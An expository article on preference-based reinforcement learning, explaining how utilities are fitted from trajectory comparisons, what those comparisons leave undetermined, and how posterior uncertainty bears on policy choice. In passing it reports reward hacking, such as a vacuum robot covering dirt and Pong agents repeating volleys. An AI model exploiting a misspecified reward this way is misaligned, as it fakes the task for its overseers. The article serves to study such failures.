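# Learning a person's utility over trajectories from comparisons, and whether policy optimisation accounts for its uncertainty

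## How do comparisons of trajectories become a policy?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a program to act when nobody can write down a satisfactory formula for acting well. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries things out, receives a number called a reward after each step, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings in more reward. In the preference-based kind, the program receives a person's choices instead of a reward. The person picks the better of two stretches of behaviour, and the program has to infer from many such choices what it should aim for. The method came out of robotics around 2011 and later played a large part in training language models.

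Most methods first use the person's choices to fit a utility function, which gives every possible trajectory a number for how good the person would find it, and then search for behaviour that scores highly. Even many thousands of choices don't determine the function completely, so the search may be using one that is wrong. How much this matters depends on the details of the method.

### A decision process with the reward left out

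In a simple example, a wheeled robot carries a full cup of water ten tiles across a kitchen, from the sink to the table. Its *state* at each moment is the tile it stands on and whether its last move spilled any water. Its *actions* are a slow move of one tile, a fast move of two, and, once at the table, setting the cup down, which ends the run. The *transition* rule gives the probability of each next state after an action. Here, a slow move never spills, while a fast one spills a little water one time in ten. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that one run of the policy produces. One policy can produce many trajectories, since spilling is partly luck.

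*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) defines the general set-up as a list of six things, (S, A, μ, δ, γ, ρ). S and A are the states and actions, μ is the distribution of starting states, δ is the transition rule, and γ is a discount factor, which can make later steps count for less. ρ replaces the reward function of an ordinary decision process and gives the probability that the person prefers one given trajectory to another. It is a probability because people make mistakes. The learner never observes ρ, only a finite list of the person's answers, some of which may contradict each other.

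A policy π then produces a trajectory τ with probability

Pr_π(τ) = μ(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · δ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Training changes only the π terms. The rest belongs to the kitchen.

To write a reward by hand, somebody has to decide how many extra moves a spill is worth, and most people have no such figure in mind. Wirth and colleagues list this kind of trade-off among four problems with hand-written rewards. Another is reward hacking, where a program earns the reward without doing the job. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, so it may cover the dirt up. Third, a designer may need to reward partial progress to guide the learner, which is hard to do without distorting the goal. Fourth, some outcomes are hard to put a number on. In a cancer-treatment task, a patient's death ought to count as infinitely bad, but infinite rewards break the standard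 algorithms, so the designer ends up choosing an arbitrary large number.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on simulated robot tasks. They then replaced the person with a program that knew the true reward, to compare how well the learner did with each kind of feedback. On the robot tasks, fitting comparisons worked much better than fitting the true reward totals, probably because the totals varied so much in size. On Atari video games, neither was consistently better.

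A person could also compare single actions or single states, but this is more work for them, because they must foresee where a fast move on tile three will eventually lead. When they compare whole trajectories, they can see the outcome. But knowing that they prefer one crossing to another doesn't tell us which moves made it better. This is called the credit assignment problem.

### Three routes from answers to behaviour

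Wirth and colleagues sort the methods by what the program learns from the answers: a policy, a preference relation, or a utility.

Learning a policy directly means searching for policies that match the person's choices. One method in the survey keeps a probability distribution over policies and raises the probability of those whose trajectories are close to the ones the person preferred. This method needs a sensible measure of distance between trajectories, which is hard to find in many tasks. Another method runs policies in pairs, has the person compare the results, and ranks the policies by how often they win. It needs no distance measure, but the answers can't be reused for new policies, so the person has to answer a great many questions.

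A preference relation is a model that predicts which of two options the person would choose, without giving either a score. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng et al., 2011) takes this approach using label ranking, which learns to order a set of options. In methods of this type, the program tries the actions available in a state, finds which ones lead to preferred trajectories, and trains a model to rank the actions in states it hasn't tried. The policy then takes the top-ranked action.

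The remaining route, which matters most here, is to learn a utility, a number U(τ) for each trajectory that is higher when the person likes the trajectory better. The program can then score a new trajectory without asking anyone, which is a great practical advantage. It is also dangerous, because the program will score trajectories quite unlike any the person has seen.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that fitting a utility function first became the dominant approach after 2017, and that for a long time hardly anyone optimised policies directly from feedback. Interest in direct optimisation has since returned, especially for language models. In *SP3O* (2026), a recent example, the algorithm cuts trajectories into segments, uses people's answers to estimate how much better one segment of a pair is than the other, and adjusts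 the policy using those estimated differences. It never fits a utility function that could score a new trajectory.

### The utility loop

In the utility route, the current policy produces some trajectories, and the program picks two of them and asks the person which is better. It adds the answer to its list and refits the utility so that, as far as possible, preferred trajectories score higher than the ones they were compared with. An optimiser then improves the policy against the new utility, and the process repeats with trajectories from the improved policy.

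Collecting more comparisons as the policy trains is worth the effort. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the fitted utility captured only part of what the game rewarded, and policy optimisation maximised that part. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley over and over.

The simplest utility is linear. The designer describes each trajectory by a short list of measured features, ψ(τ), and the utility is a weighted sum of them:

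U(τ) = θᵀψ(τ).

We use the comparisons to find the weights θ. For the kitchen robot, ψ(τ) could be the numbers of moves and spills. If each move lowers utility by one unit, which only fixes the scale, and each spill lowers it by w, then θ = (−1, −w) and U(τ) = −(moves) − w · (spills).

Many methods go further and assume that the utility of a trajectory is a sum over its steps. If each state and action has its own features φ(s, a), and ψ(τ) = Σₜ γᵗφ(sₜ, aₜ), then

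U(τ) = Σₜ γᵗU(sₜ, aₜ), with U(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a).

Wirth and colleagues note that in practice everyone sets γ to 1 here, because the person comparing trajectories shouldn't have to think about discounting. The kitchen utility already has this additive form, since each move adds −1 and each state with a fresh spill adds −w. The step utilities U(s, a) needn't be linear. A neural network can compute them, and they are still summed over the steps.

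A policy produces trajectories by chance, so the optimiser can't simply pick the best one. It looks for the policy with the highest utility on average:

π* = arg max_π E_{τ∼π}[U(τ)].

In their earlier survey, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth and Fürnkranz write this average for a linear utility as the weights multiplied by the policy's average features. A robot that always moves fast makes 5 moves and spills 0.5 times on average, so its expected utility is −5 − 0.5w. A robot that always moves slowly makes 10 moves and never spills, so its expected utility is −10.

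A utility can be defined over whole trajectories or over single steps. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms need a number at every step, which a step utility supplies. A step utility also carries over more easily to a new task, but it assumes that the person's judgement adds up step by step and depends only on what the state records. A person might mind a second spill more than the first because the floor is already wet. If the robot's state records only whether the last move spilled, a step utility has to give both spills the same penalty.

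A utility defined over whole trajectories can give the second spill any weight. But it gives the optimiser only one number per run, with no indication of which actions produced it. The usual approach is to vary the policy's parameters, run it and keep the values that score well. Wirth and colleagues put the practical limit for such searches at around a hundred parameters.

### From robot swarms to language models

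Kaufmann and colleagues trace the field to two papers written independently in 2011. One was the action-ranking paper by Cheng and co-workers. The other, *Preference-Based Policy Learning* by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, was motivated by swarms of small robots. A designer may know what the swarm should do together but not what each robot should do, and so can neither write a reward for it nor demonstrate the behaviour. With their method, the expert only has to tell better behaviour from worse. The robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, the program fits a linear utility to the rankings, and the robot generates new candidates by random variation, with a bonus for differing from earlier ones. The features were the shares of time the robot spent in various combinations of sensor and motor readings. Shares depend on the length of the run, so this was a utility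 of whole trajectories. The method was tested only on one robot finding its way through a maze and two robots learning to move in step.

A year later, in *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) chose the demonstrations more carefully and got competent policies from about two dozen rankings. They tested the method on a simulated cancer treatment and on a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley.

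Christiano and colleagues scaled up this approach. They replaced the hand-built features with neural networks and the whole trajectories with video clips of one to two seconds, adding up step utilities over each clip. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work, using less than ten times as much human time. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. On Atari, 5,500 human comparisons were enough to match ordinary reinforcement learning on some games but not others, and the agent never got past the first level of Qbert. In the best-known result, 900 comparisons, given in under an hour, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function.

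Comparing clips raises a difficulty, because two clips usually start from different situations. A person may prefer one because the robot started in a better position, not because it acted better. Wirth and colleagues wrote, in the same year, that they knew of no algorithm able to deal with such comparisons. Christiano and colleagues accepted that the different starts make an answer harder to interpret, but reported that their method still learned well. Both claims can be true, because the method does not correct for different starts and did not need to on the tasks they tested.

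With language models, the decision process has only one step. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. OpenAI trained a model on these rankings to give each prompt and response a single score, then used reinforcement learning to tune the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Each episode consists of one prompt and one response. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) formalises this by treating the prompt as the state and the complete response as a single action. The response serves as the trajectory, and because there is only one step, a utility over trajectories is the same as a utility over steps.

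Two facts limit how far the utility fitted in the InstructGPT work can be trusted. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so no single utility could have matched all their answers. Also, although the loop can be repeated indefinitely, most of the comparisons were between responses from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. Optimisation therefore moved the policy towards kinds of responses that the contractors had seen less often.

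### One utility out of many

In the kitchen example, suppose the person has watched a slow crossing with no spill and a fast crossing with one, and preferred the slow one. The slow crossing has utility −10 and the fast one −5 − w. If the person's answer was free of error, we know only that w is greater than 5.

If the program settles on w = 6, the robot will move fast, because moving fast scores −8 and moving slowly scores −10. If it settles on w = 20, the robot will move slowly, because moving fast then scores −15. Both values fit the person's answer perfectly. Asking the person to compare more direct crossings won't help, because no two of them differ by more than five moves, so every w above 5 ranks them all in the same order. The choice of policy depends on whether w is above or below 10. Finding that out requires a new kind of comparison, such as one between a slow detour of fifteen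 moves and the fast crossing with one spill.

Some early work took uncertainty about the utility into account. In *APRIL* (2012), Akrour and colleagues stopped relying on one fitted set of weights and considered all the weights consistent with the rankings. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) kept a posterior, a probability distribution over the possible utilities given the answers so far, and scored each trajectory by its average utility under it. The large systems have mostly optimised a single utility instead. Christiano and colleagues trained several networks on different samples of the comparisons and used their disagreement to decide what to ask next, but they averaged the networks into one utility for the optimiser. InstructGPT's optimiser used a single reward model. Both systems were trained to find the utility that makes the observed answers most probable,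 and Wirth and colleagues remark that this way of fitting "disregards the uncertainty".

The optimiser gets one utility, although many would have fitted the comparisons. Sometimes they would all lead to the same policy, so it doesn't matter which one the optimiser gets. The question is when they would lead to different policies, and what the optimiser should do then.

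## What do the comparisons leave unknown about the utility?

In the kitchen example, one comparison left every spill penalty w above 5 possible, assuming the person answered without error. Learners can't rely on that assumption over hundreds of answers, because a single mistake would permanently rule out the true utility. They therefore treat each answer as random, with a probability that depends on the difference in utility between the two trajectories. This noise model is also the learner's only basis for estimating the sizes of utility differences, so some of what the learner seems to know about the person is an assumption about how people make mistakes.

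### How often does the better trajectory win?

Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard tool for ranking players from the results of their matches. Write Δ = U(τ₁) − U(τ₂) for the lead of the first trajectory over the second. The probability that the person prefers τ₁ is then

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp U(τ₁) / (exp U(τ₁) + exp U(τ₂)) = σ(Δ), with σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

A lead of zero gives 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%.

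The probit model assumes that the person perceives each trajectory's utility with an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and picks the trajectory that seems better. The difference between the two errors has standard deviation √2·s, so the person picks a trajectory whose utility is higher by Δ with probability Φ(Δ/(√2·s)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry model results if the errors instead follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

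In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues used a third, "ridge" model. The person never errs when the lead is larger than some margin δ. Inside the margin, the probability of preferring τ₁ rises in a straight line, (δ + Δ)/(2δ). Since nobody knows δ, they let it take any value from 0 to a ceiling M with equal probability and averaged over it, which gives

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = ½ + (Δ/2M) · (1 + ln(M/|Δ|)) for |Δ| up to M.

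A lead of a tenth of M gives 67%, half of M gives 92%, and M gives certainty. δ is also allowed to vary from answer to answer. With a fixed δ, one gross blunder could stop the learner from ever finding a utility consistent with the other answers. A varying δ is safer and suits people who change their minds, though learning may be slower.

The models differ most in how they treat blunders. Suppose the person picked a trajectory that is five units worse under some candidate utility. Bradley–Terry gives that answer a probability of 0.7%, and the probit model with s = 1 gives it 0.02%. A ridge model with M = 4 gives it zero, so this one answer eliminates the candidate. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. Every answer then has a probability of at least 5%, so no single blunder is strong evidence against a candidate.

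### The best fit and the posterior

Suppose the person has answered N comparisons. For each one, let xᵢ be the features of the preferred trajectory minus those of the other. With a linear utility, the lead is θᵀxᵢ. If the answers are independent of each other once we know θ, the probability of all of them together, called the likelihood, is

L(θ) = ∏ᵢ σ(θᵀxᵢ).

The best-fit utility has the weights that make L(θ) as large as possible. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives

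Σᵢ (1 − σ(θᵀxᵢ)) · xᵢ = 0.

Each answer moves the weights towards the features of the preferred trajectory, in proportion to the probability of the opposite answer under the current weights. An answer that already has 99% probability under those weights barely changes them.

The posterior keeps every θ and weights it by how well it fits and how plausible it was beforehand:

p(θ | answers) ∝ p(θ) · L(θ).

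In a simple example, the utility depends on one feature, whose weight θ is −1, 0 or 1, each equally likely at the start. The person compares four pairs of trajectories. One trajectory in each pair has one more unit of the feature, and the person prefers it in three of the four pairs. The likelihood of these choices is σ(θ)³ · σ(−θ).

| θ | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
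| 0 | 0.33 | 0.063 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.105 | 0.58 |

The best fit is θ = 1, twice the posterior mean of 0.58 − 0.08 = 0.50. If θ could take any value, the best fit would be ln 3, about 1.10, which predicts exactly the observed three out of four. Either way, a learner that keeps only the best fit ignores a 42% chance that the feature is worthless or harmful.

Even a learner that knew θ = 1 for certain couldn't predict the fifth answer reliably, because the person would still pick the lower trajectory 27% of the time. More comparisons don't reduce this noise in the answers, but they often reduce uncertainty about θ, and so about the utility. If the person had made forty comparisons and preferred the higher trajectory in thirty, the posterior probability of θ = 1 would be 0.99, though the answers would be just as noisy. In the kitchen example, by contrast, the person made no errors but w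 was still largely undetermined. Noise and uncertainty about the utility are easy to confuse, because a predicted probability of 50% can mean that two trajectories are known to be equally good or that the learner has no idea which is better.

### Perfect agreement sends the best fit to infinity

If the person prefers the higher trajectory all four times, the likelihood is σ(θ)⁴. This is 0.29 at θ = 1 and 0.97 at θ = 5, and it keeps rising as θ grows, so there is no finite best fit. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) gives a sports example in which one player has beaten another five times out of five. The best fit then makes every future win certain, which correctly summarizes the likelihood but is rarely a good prediction.

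Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result on when this happens to a list of separately scored items. The best fit is finite only if every way of dividing the items into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other. The best fit for a linear utility is also infinite whenever some weights rank every pair correctly, because doubling those weights makes every answer more probable. In the kitchen example, with the penalty for a move held at one unit, the probability of preferring the slow, clean crossing is σ(w − 5). One answer favouring that crossing therefore makes the best-fit w infinite, and the robot would treat a spill as infinitely bad.

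The cause is a hidden prior, as *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) explains. Maximising the likelihood amounts to assuming that all scores are equally plausible, however large, and nearly all the scores on an infinite line are enormous. The paper instead uses a prior that has the same effect as adding two imaginary games for each player, one won and one lost. A more common remedy is the ridge penalty (unrelated to the ridge noise model), which subtracts a multiple of the squared weights from the log-likelihood. This finds the peak of the posterior under a normal prior. With a standard normal prior, four answers out of four give θ ≈ 1.04, and three out of four give 0.51, compared with 1.10 without the penalty. With so few answers, the estimate depends as much on the prior as on the person's answers.

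### Directions that nobody compared

Suppose two of the ten kitchen tiles are covered by a rug, and the person may or may not mind wheels on it. Every direct crossing rolls over both tiles, so the number of rug tiles is the same in any two direct crossings. The difference in this feature is therefore zero, and its weight has no effect on any θᵀxᵢ.

We can add the rug to the small case as a second feature, whose weight is also −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the first. The likelihood depends only on the first weight, so the posterior for the rug weight stays at one third for each value, however many comparisons the person answers. Every value of the rug weight fits the answers equally well, so the best-fit method doesn't determine it. Adding a ridge penalty sets it to zero, which looks like a finding that the person doesn't care about the rug, even though none of the comparisons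 tested that.

With many features, the gap may lie along a combination of them instead of a single one. The *covariance of feature differences* makes such gaps visible:

Σ = (1/N) · Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

For any direction v in the space of weights, vᵀΣv is the average squared difference between the compared trajectories along v. In the small case, this average is 1 along the first feature and 0 along the second.

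Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a bound on the error of the best fit in terms of this matrix. If θ̂ is the best fit, θ* the truth and k the number of features, then with high probability

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*) ≤ C · k/N,

leaving out a term for the confidence level. The bound shrinks as comparisons accumulate, which is the sense in which the best fit converges to the truth. But an error in the rug weight gets multiplied by zero, so the bound holds however wrong that weight is. The constant C also grows steeply with the largest utilities the model allows, because an answer that was almost certain in advance carries little information.

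Zhu and colleagues also give an example in which the gap does no harm. Two actions have the features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Because the first feature is the same for both, comparing them gives no information about its weight, but that weight can't affect the choice between them either. The rug feature is like this as long as the robot goes straight, but its unknown weight matters once the optimiser evaluates a detour.

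### An additive constant and a scale

The additive constant is the least serious unknown. Answers depend only on differences in utility, so adding 100 to the utility of every trajectory changes neither the answers nor which policy is best. With language models, people usually compare responses to the same prompt, which leaves a separate constant unknown for each prompt. These constants don't affect which policy is best either, because the model doesn't choose its prompts.

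A constant added to every *step* is more dangerous. If all the compared clips have the same length, it adds the same amount to each, so the person's answers can't reveal it. But it can change which behaviour is best when complete runs vary in length. Suppose the kitchen robot loses one unit per move. If two units are added to every step, it gains one per move, so it does best to wander and never put the cup down. Christiano and colleagues note that their comparisons leave the position of the rewards "underdetermined", and they shift the fitted step utilities to average zero, a convention that doesn't come from the person's answers.

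Comparisons also leave the utility's scale unknown. The Bradley–Terry model often includes a parameter β for how reliable the person is, so that the probability is σ(βΔ). Doubling all utilities and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Most methods set β to 1, so they measure utility in units of the person's noise. Multiplying a utility by a positive number doesn't change which policy maximises it, but the scale matters when a method averages several utilities or weighs utility against something else.

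### An order without sizes

If the person never made mistakes, their comparisons of single trajectories would show only how they rank them. Suppose they always prefer crossing A to crossing B, and B to crossing C. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, and so do 3, 2 and −100. The ranking is enough to choose between trajectories, but not always between policies, because a policy can lead to different trajectories with different probabilities. Suppose one policy always produces B, and another produces A nine times in ten and C otherwise. The second policy has a higher expected utility than the first under the first set of utilities (2.8 against 2), but a lower one under the second set (−7.3 against 2).

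Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what an unlimited supply of comparisons could determine. Noisy answers can determine more than perfect ones. If Bradley–Terry is exactly right and β is known, then how often the person prefers A to B gives the size of the difference in utility between them. Perfect answers show only which trajectory the person prefers, and that is not enough to find the best policy when the environment is random.

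But the sizes then depend on the noise model. If a person prefers A to B 75% of the time and B to C 95% of the time, the gap between B and C is 2.7 times the gap between A and B under Bradley–Terry, 2.4 times under the probit model, and 1.8 times under the ridge model with a fixed δ. From these same answers, the ridge model ranks a policy that produces A 68% of the time and C otherwise above a policy that always produces B, while the other two models rank it below. More data could in principle show which model is right, but it would take about a thousand comparisons of A and C to distinguish Bradley–Terry, which predicts that the person will prefer A 98.3% of the time, from the probit model, which predicts 99.0%.

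The person could reveal the sizes of the utility differences without a noise model by comparing gambles, such as B for certain against a 68% chance of A. Skalse and colleagues show that consistent answers to all such questions would determine the utility of every possible trajectory up to a constant and a scale, a result that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. The methods described so far ask people to compare particular trajectories instead.

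### Splitting a trajectory's utility into steps

A learner that knew the utility of every complete trajectory still wouldn't know how to divide it among the steps. Suppose the kitchen robot gains an extra unit for each tile it moves towards the table, loses one for each tile it moves back, and loses ten when it sets the cup down. These changes cancel over any complete run from sink to table, so the run's total utility stays the same even though its steps have different utilities. This is called potential shaping, and it is known not to change which policies are best. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited Bradley–Terry answers about complete trajectories leave nothing unknown except the constant, the potential shaping and the utilities of steps that can never occur. If the person could also compare fragments of every length, down to single steps, the answers would determine how the utility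 is divided among the steps.

How the utility is split between steps can still cause errors in practice. People compare a few hundred clips of one fixed length, so a network can fit their answers with step utilities that add up correctly over those clips but are wrong elsewhere. Some learners also use the value of each step on its own, without adding up what follows, so they lose the protection that potential shaping gives.

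Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) measured the damage in *PAWS*. They trained a network to estimate each action's advantage, meaning how good it is compared with the alternatives in the same state. The network learned from comparisons of 64-step segments, using a Bradley–Terry model on the summed advantages. They then trained a policy to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones. Their own method gives every action in a segment the same weight, which depends on the segment's total. The version they compared it with weights each action by its own estimated advantage, so the policy it learns depends on how the network splits the total among the actions.

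On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 comparisons, policies trained on segment totals succeeded 78% of the time, while policies trained on single steps succeeded 67% or 63% of the time, depending on the type of network. With 50 comparisons, the success rates were about 51% for segment totals and about 40% and 44% for single steps. Another experiment isolated the cause better by keeping one trained advantage network and changing only the length of the pieces over which its values were added up. Success fell from 78% with 64-step pieces to 76% with 32 steps, 70% with 16 and 64% with 8, so the totals contained usable information that the individual steps did not.

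Two features of the experiments favour segment totals. A trained expert policy supplied the answers, and the recordings came from four policies of different quality, so a segment tended to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better where segments mix good and bad actions. The experiments are therefore good evidence that comparisons of long segments determine step values poorly, but not that learners should always avoid using step values.

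### Computing the posterior

The small case needed three multiplications. Twenty features with three possible weights each would need about 3.5 billion, and in practice weights are continuous, so larger problems need approximations.

*Sampling* replaces the posterior with a long list of weights, drawn so that the number from each region is about proportional to its posterior probability. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) used elliptical slice sampling, which works when the prior is normal. From the current weights θ, the sampler draws a second set ν from the prior and a random threshold below the likelihood of θ. It then tries a point on the ellipse that passes through both, θ·cos α + ν·sin α. It moves there if the likelihood is above the threshold; otherwise, it narrows the range of angles around θ and tries again.

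The sampler needs no derivatives, so it can handle a likelihood that jumps wherever a pair of trajectories changes order. The likelihood was designed this way so that getting one more answer right always counts for more than increasing the margin on answers that are already right. The drawback is that sampling takes a lot of computation. The experiments discarded 100,000 samples while the sampler settled and used another 100,000 to estimate the utility. They tested both the most likely sample and the average of all the samples as the utility to optimise.

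The *Laplace approximation* is far cheaper. It finds the peak of the posterior and fits a normal distribution there with the same curvature. If pᵢ is the predicted probability of answer i at the peak, and the prior is normal with variance 1/λ for each weight, the covariance of that distribution is

(λI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

This is again the covariance of feature differences, with each comparison weighted by how uncertain its outcome was. In the small case with a standard normal prior, the posterior peaks at 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.72, so there is about a one in four chance that the weight is negative. The rug weight correctly keeps its prior variance.

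Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) simplified the calculation further in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They coded each answer as +½ or −½ and treated it as an ordinary measurement of the utility difference, so linear regression gives a mean and a covariance directly. With λ = 1, the small case has a mean of 0.2. In their linear noise model the probability is ½ + Δ, so the higher trajectory has a predicted 70% chance of winning. The variance of the first weight falls to a fifth of its starting value relative to that of the rug weight.

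A *Gaussian process* doesn't need a fixed list of weights. It models the utilities of any set of trajectories as jointly normal, with similar trajectories having similar utilities. Comparisons narrow the range of plausible utilities for trajectories like those the person has seen, but the range stays as wide as the prior's for unfamiliar ones. Gaussian processes often did best in simulations by Novoseller and colleagues, although the paper's theoretical guarantee covers only linear regression. Someone still has to specify how quickly similarity falls with distance. Akrour and colleagues point to earlier work in which a handful of comparisons was too little evidence to tune such settings, and performance suffered.

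For large neural networks, researchers mostly estimate uncertainty about the utility with *ensembles*, which are groups of networks. Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble to choose which questions to ask. They trained each network on a sample of the comparisons drawn with replacement, so some answers appeared several times and others not at all. They normalised each network's output before averaging because each has its own arbitrary constant and scale. They called the networks' disagreement a crude approximation to the uncertainty, and on some tasks using it to choose questions gave worse results than choosing them at random.

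The small case shows how an ensemble can differ from a posterior. Each member is fitted to four answers drawn with replacement from the original four, three of which favoured the higher trajectory, and takes the best-fitting θ on the grid. About 74% of members get θ = 1, 21% get 0 and 5% get −1, whereas the posterior probabilities are 58%, 34% and 8%. The ensemble is more confident because each member is a best fit and ignores the prior. Nearly a third of the members draw only answers that favour the higher trajectory, and without the grid or a penalty, their θ would grow without bound. No answer changes the rug's weight, so each member keeps the weight it started with, and the ensemble's disagreement about the rug depends on how the networks were initialised.

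## Is the average utility enough to choose a policy?

A learner that maximises expected utility can average all the candidate utilities in its posterior into one utility function and optimise that, even if there are thousands of candidates, each with its own best policy. How widely the candidates spread around their average does not affect the choice of policy. This result depends on several conditions. One is that all the candidates share a scale, which is harder to ensure than it looks.

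### Swapping two averages

Take any policy π. It produces trajectory τ with probability Pr_π(τ), and the posterior gives each utility U a probability p(U). Averaged over both, the policy's expected utility is

J(π) = Σ_U p(U) · Σ_τ Pr_π(τ) · U(τ).

Pr_π(τ) doesn't depend on U, because how often the robot spills has nothing to do with how much the person minds. We can therefore add up the same terms in the other order:

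J(π) = Σ_τ Pr_π(τ) · Σ_U p(U) · U(τ) = E_{τ∼π}[Ū(τ)],

where Ū(τ) is the posterior mean utility of τ. The right-hand side is the ordinary objective of reinforcement learning, with Ū as the utility. Whatever policy maximises it is the Bayes policy. The argument needs the averages to be finite, but U doesn't have to be linear or a sum over steps.

In the kitchen, the fast robot's expected utility is −5 − 0.5w, so its average over the posterior is −5 − 0.5 · E[w]. If the learner is certain that w = 9, moving fast scores −9.5, which is better than the −10 for moving slowly. If w is instead 6 with probability 0.9 and 36 with probability 0.1, the mean is still 9, so the robot should still move fast, although there is a 10% chance that this is 13 units worse than moving slowly.

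Ramachandran and Amir proved this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) for a learner that infers the utility by watching an expert act. The same argument applies to comparisons because it doesn't depend on where the posterior came from. They minimised expected loss, where loss is the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best policy for the true utility would achieve. The best achievable utility doesn't depend on which policy the learner picks, so minimising expected loss selects the same policy as maximising expected utility.

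The theorem covers too many ways of combining the losses from different starting states. It includes the square root of the sum of squares, but the proof works only for sums. Suppose there are two equally probable hypotheses and two starting states. One policy loses 1 unit from the first state under the first hypothesis and 1 unit from the second state under the second hypothesis. Another policy loses 1 unit from each state under the first hypothesis and nothing under the second. Both policies have the same average loss in each state, but the expected root of the sum of squares is 1 for the first policy and 0.71 for the second, so average rewards aren't enough to choose between them. This problem disappears when the learner averages over a fixed distribution of starting states, as in the derivation above.

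With a linear utility, averaging is especially easy:

Ū(τ) = E[θ]ᵀψ(τ).

When policies are ranked by average utility, only the posterior's mean weight vector matters. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues searched for policies whose average features scored highest under these mean weights. In 2016, Wirth and colleagues averaged their sampled weights for the same purpose.

### The most probable utility can choose differently

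Suppose a learner has to choose between a safe policy S and a gamble G, and has two hypotheses about the person's utility.

| | Probability | Utility of S | Utility of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.6 | 1 | 3 |
| H2 | 0.4 | 1 | −4 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.2 |

If the learner keeps only the most probable hypothesis, H1 (the *mode* of the posterior), it picks G, because under H1 G has utility 3 and S has utility 1. The Bayes policy is S, even though H1 is more likely to be true, because a wrong choice loses 5 units of utility under H2 and only 2 under H1.

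The Bayes policy may not be the best policy under any single hypothesis. For example, a third policy C with utility 2.5 under H1 and 0.5 under H2 would have the highest average of the three, 1.7, even though G beats it under H1 and S beats it under H2. A learner that optimises for only one hypothesis would never choose C.

The kitchen robot has the same problem when the posterior is skewed. Suppose the learner's prior for the spill penalty w is exponential with mean 8, and the person's one error-free answer rules out every penalty below 5. The most probable penalty is then 5, but the mean is 13 because of the long tail of larger values. The robot therefore moves fast if it uses the mode (a utility of −7.5, against −10 for moving slowly), but slowly if it uses the mean, which lowers the utility of moving fast to −11.5.

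This can't happen with a linear utility if the posterior over the weights is symmetric and has a single peak, because the mean and the peak then both lie at the centre. The Laplace approximation always has this shape, so its covariance doesn't affect which policy has the highest expected utility. Symmetry alone isn't enough, because a symmetric posterior for one weight with peaks near −1 and 1 has its mean at 0, far from both.

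Ramachandran and Amir preferred the mean partly because their posteriors typically had several peaks, so the highest one wasn't representative. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), argued for the mode. In their example, an agent moves along a chain of five states. One action steps right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always goes to the left end. The true reward is 1 at the right end, 0.1 at the left end and zero in between, so the agent should always try to go right. The learner sees an expert do this in every state and infers the two end rewards. The policy that is optimal for the posterior mean chooses the wrong action in the leftmost state, or in two states if the prior is uniform. The policy that is optimal for the mode chooses the right action in every state under either prior.

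A learner that wants the highest expected utility should include rewards that are inconsistent with the expert's behaviour, in proportion to their probability, although Choi and Kim criticise the mean for including infinitely many of them. Their example gives these rewards too much probability, because its noise model allows for mistakes and this expert made none. The normal priors also favour the mode. They are centred on the true rewards, but restricting rewards to between 0 and 1 cuts off their tails. This moves the prior means to about 0.47 at the left end and 0.54 at the right, while the peaks stay at the true rewards.

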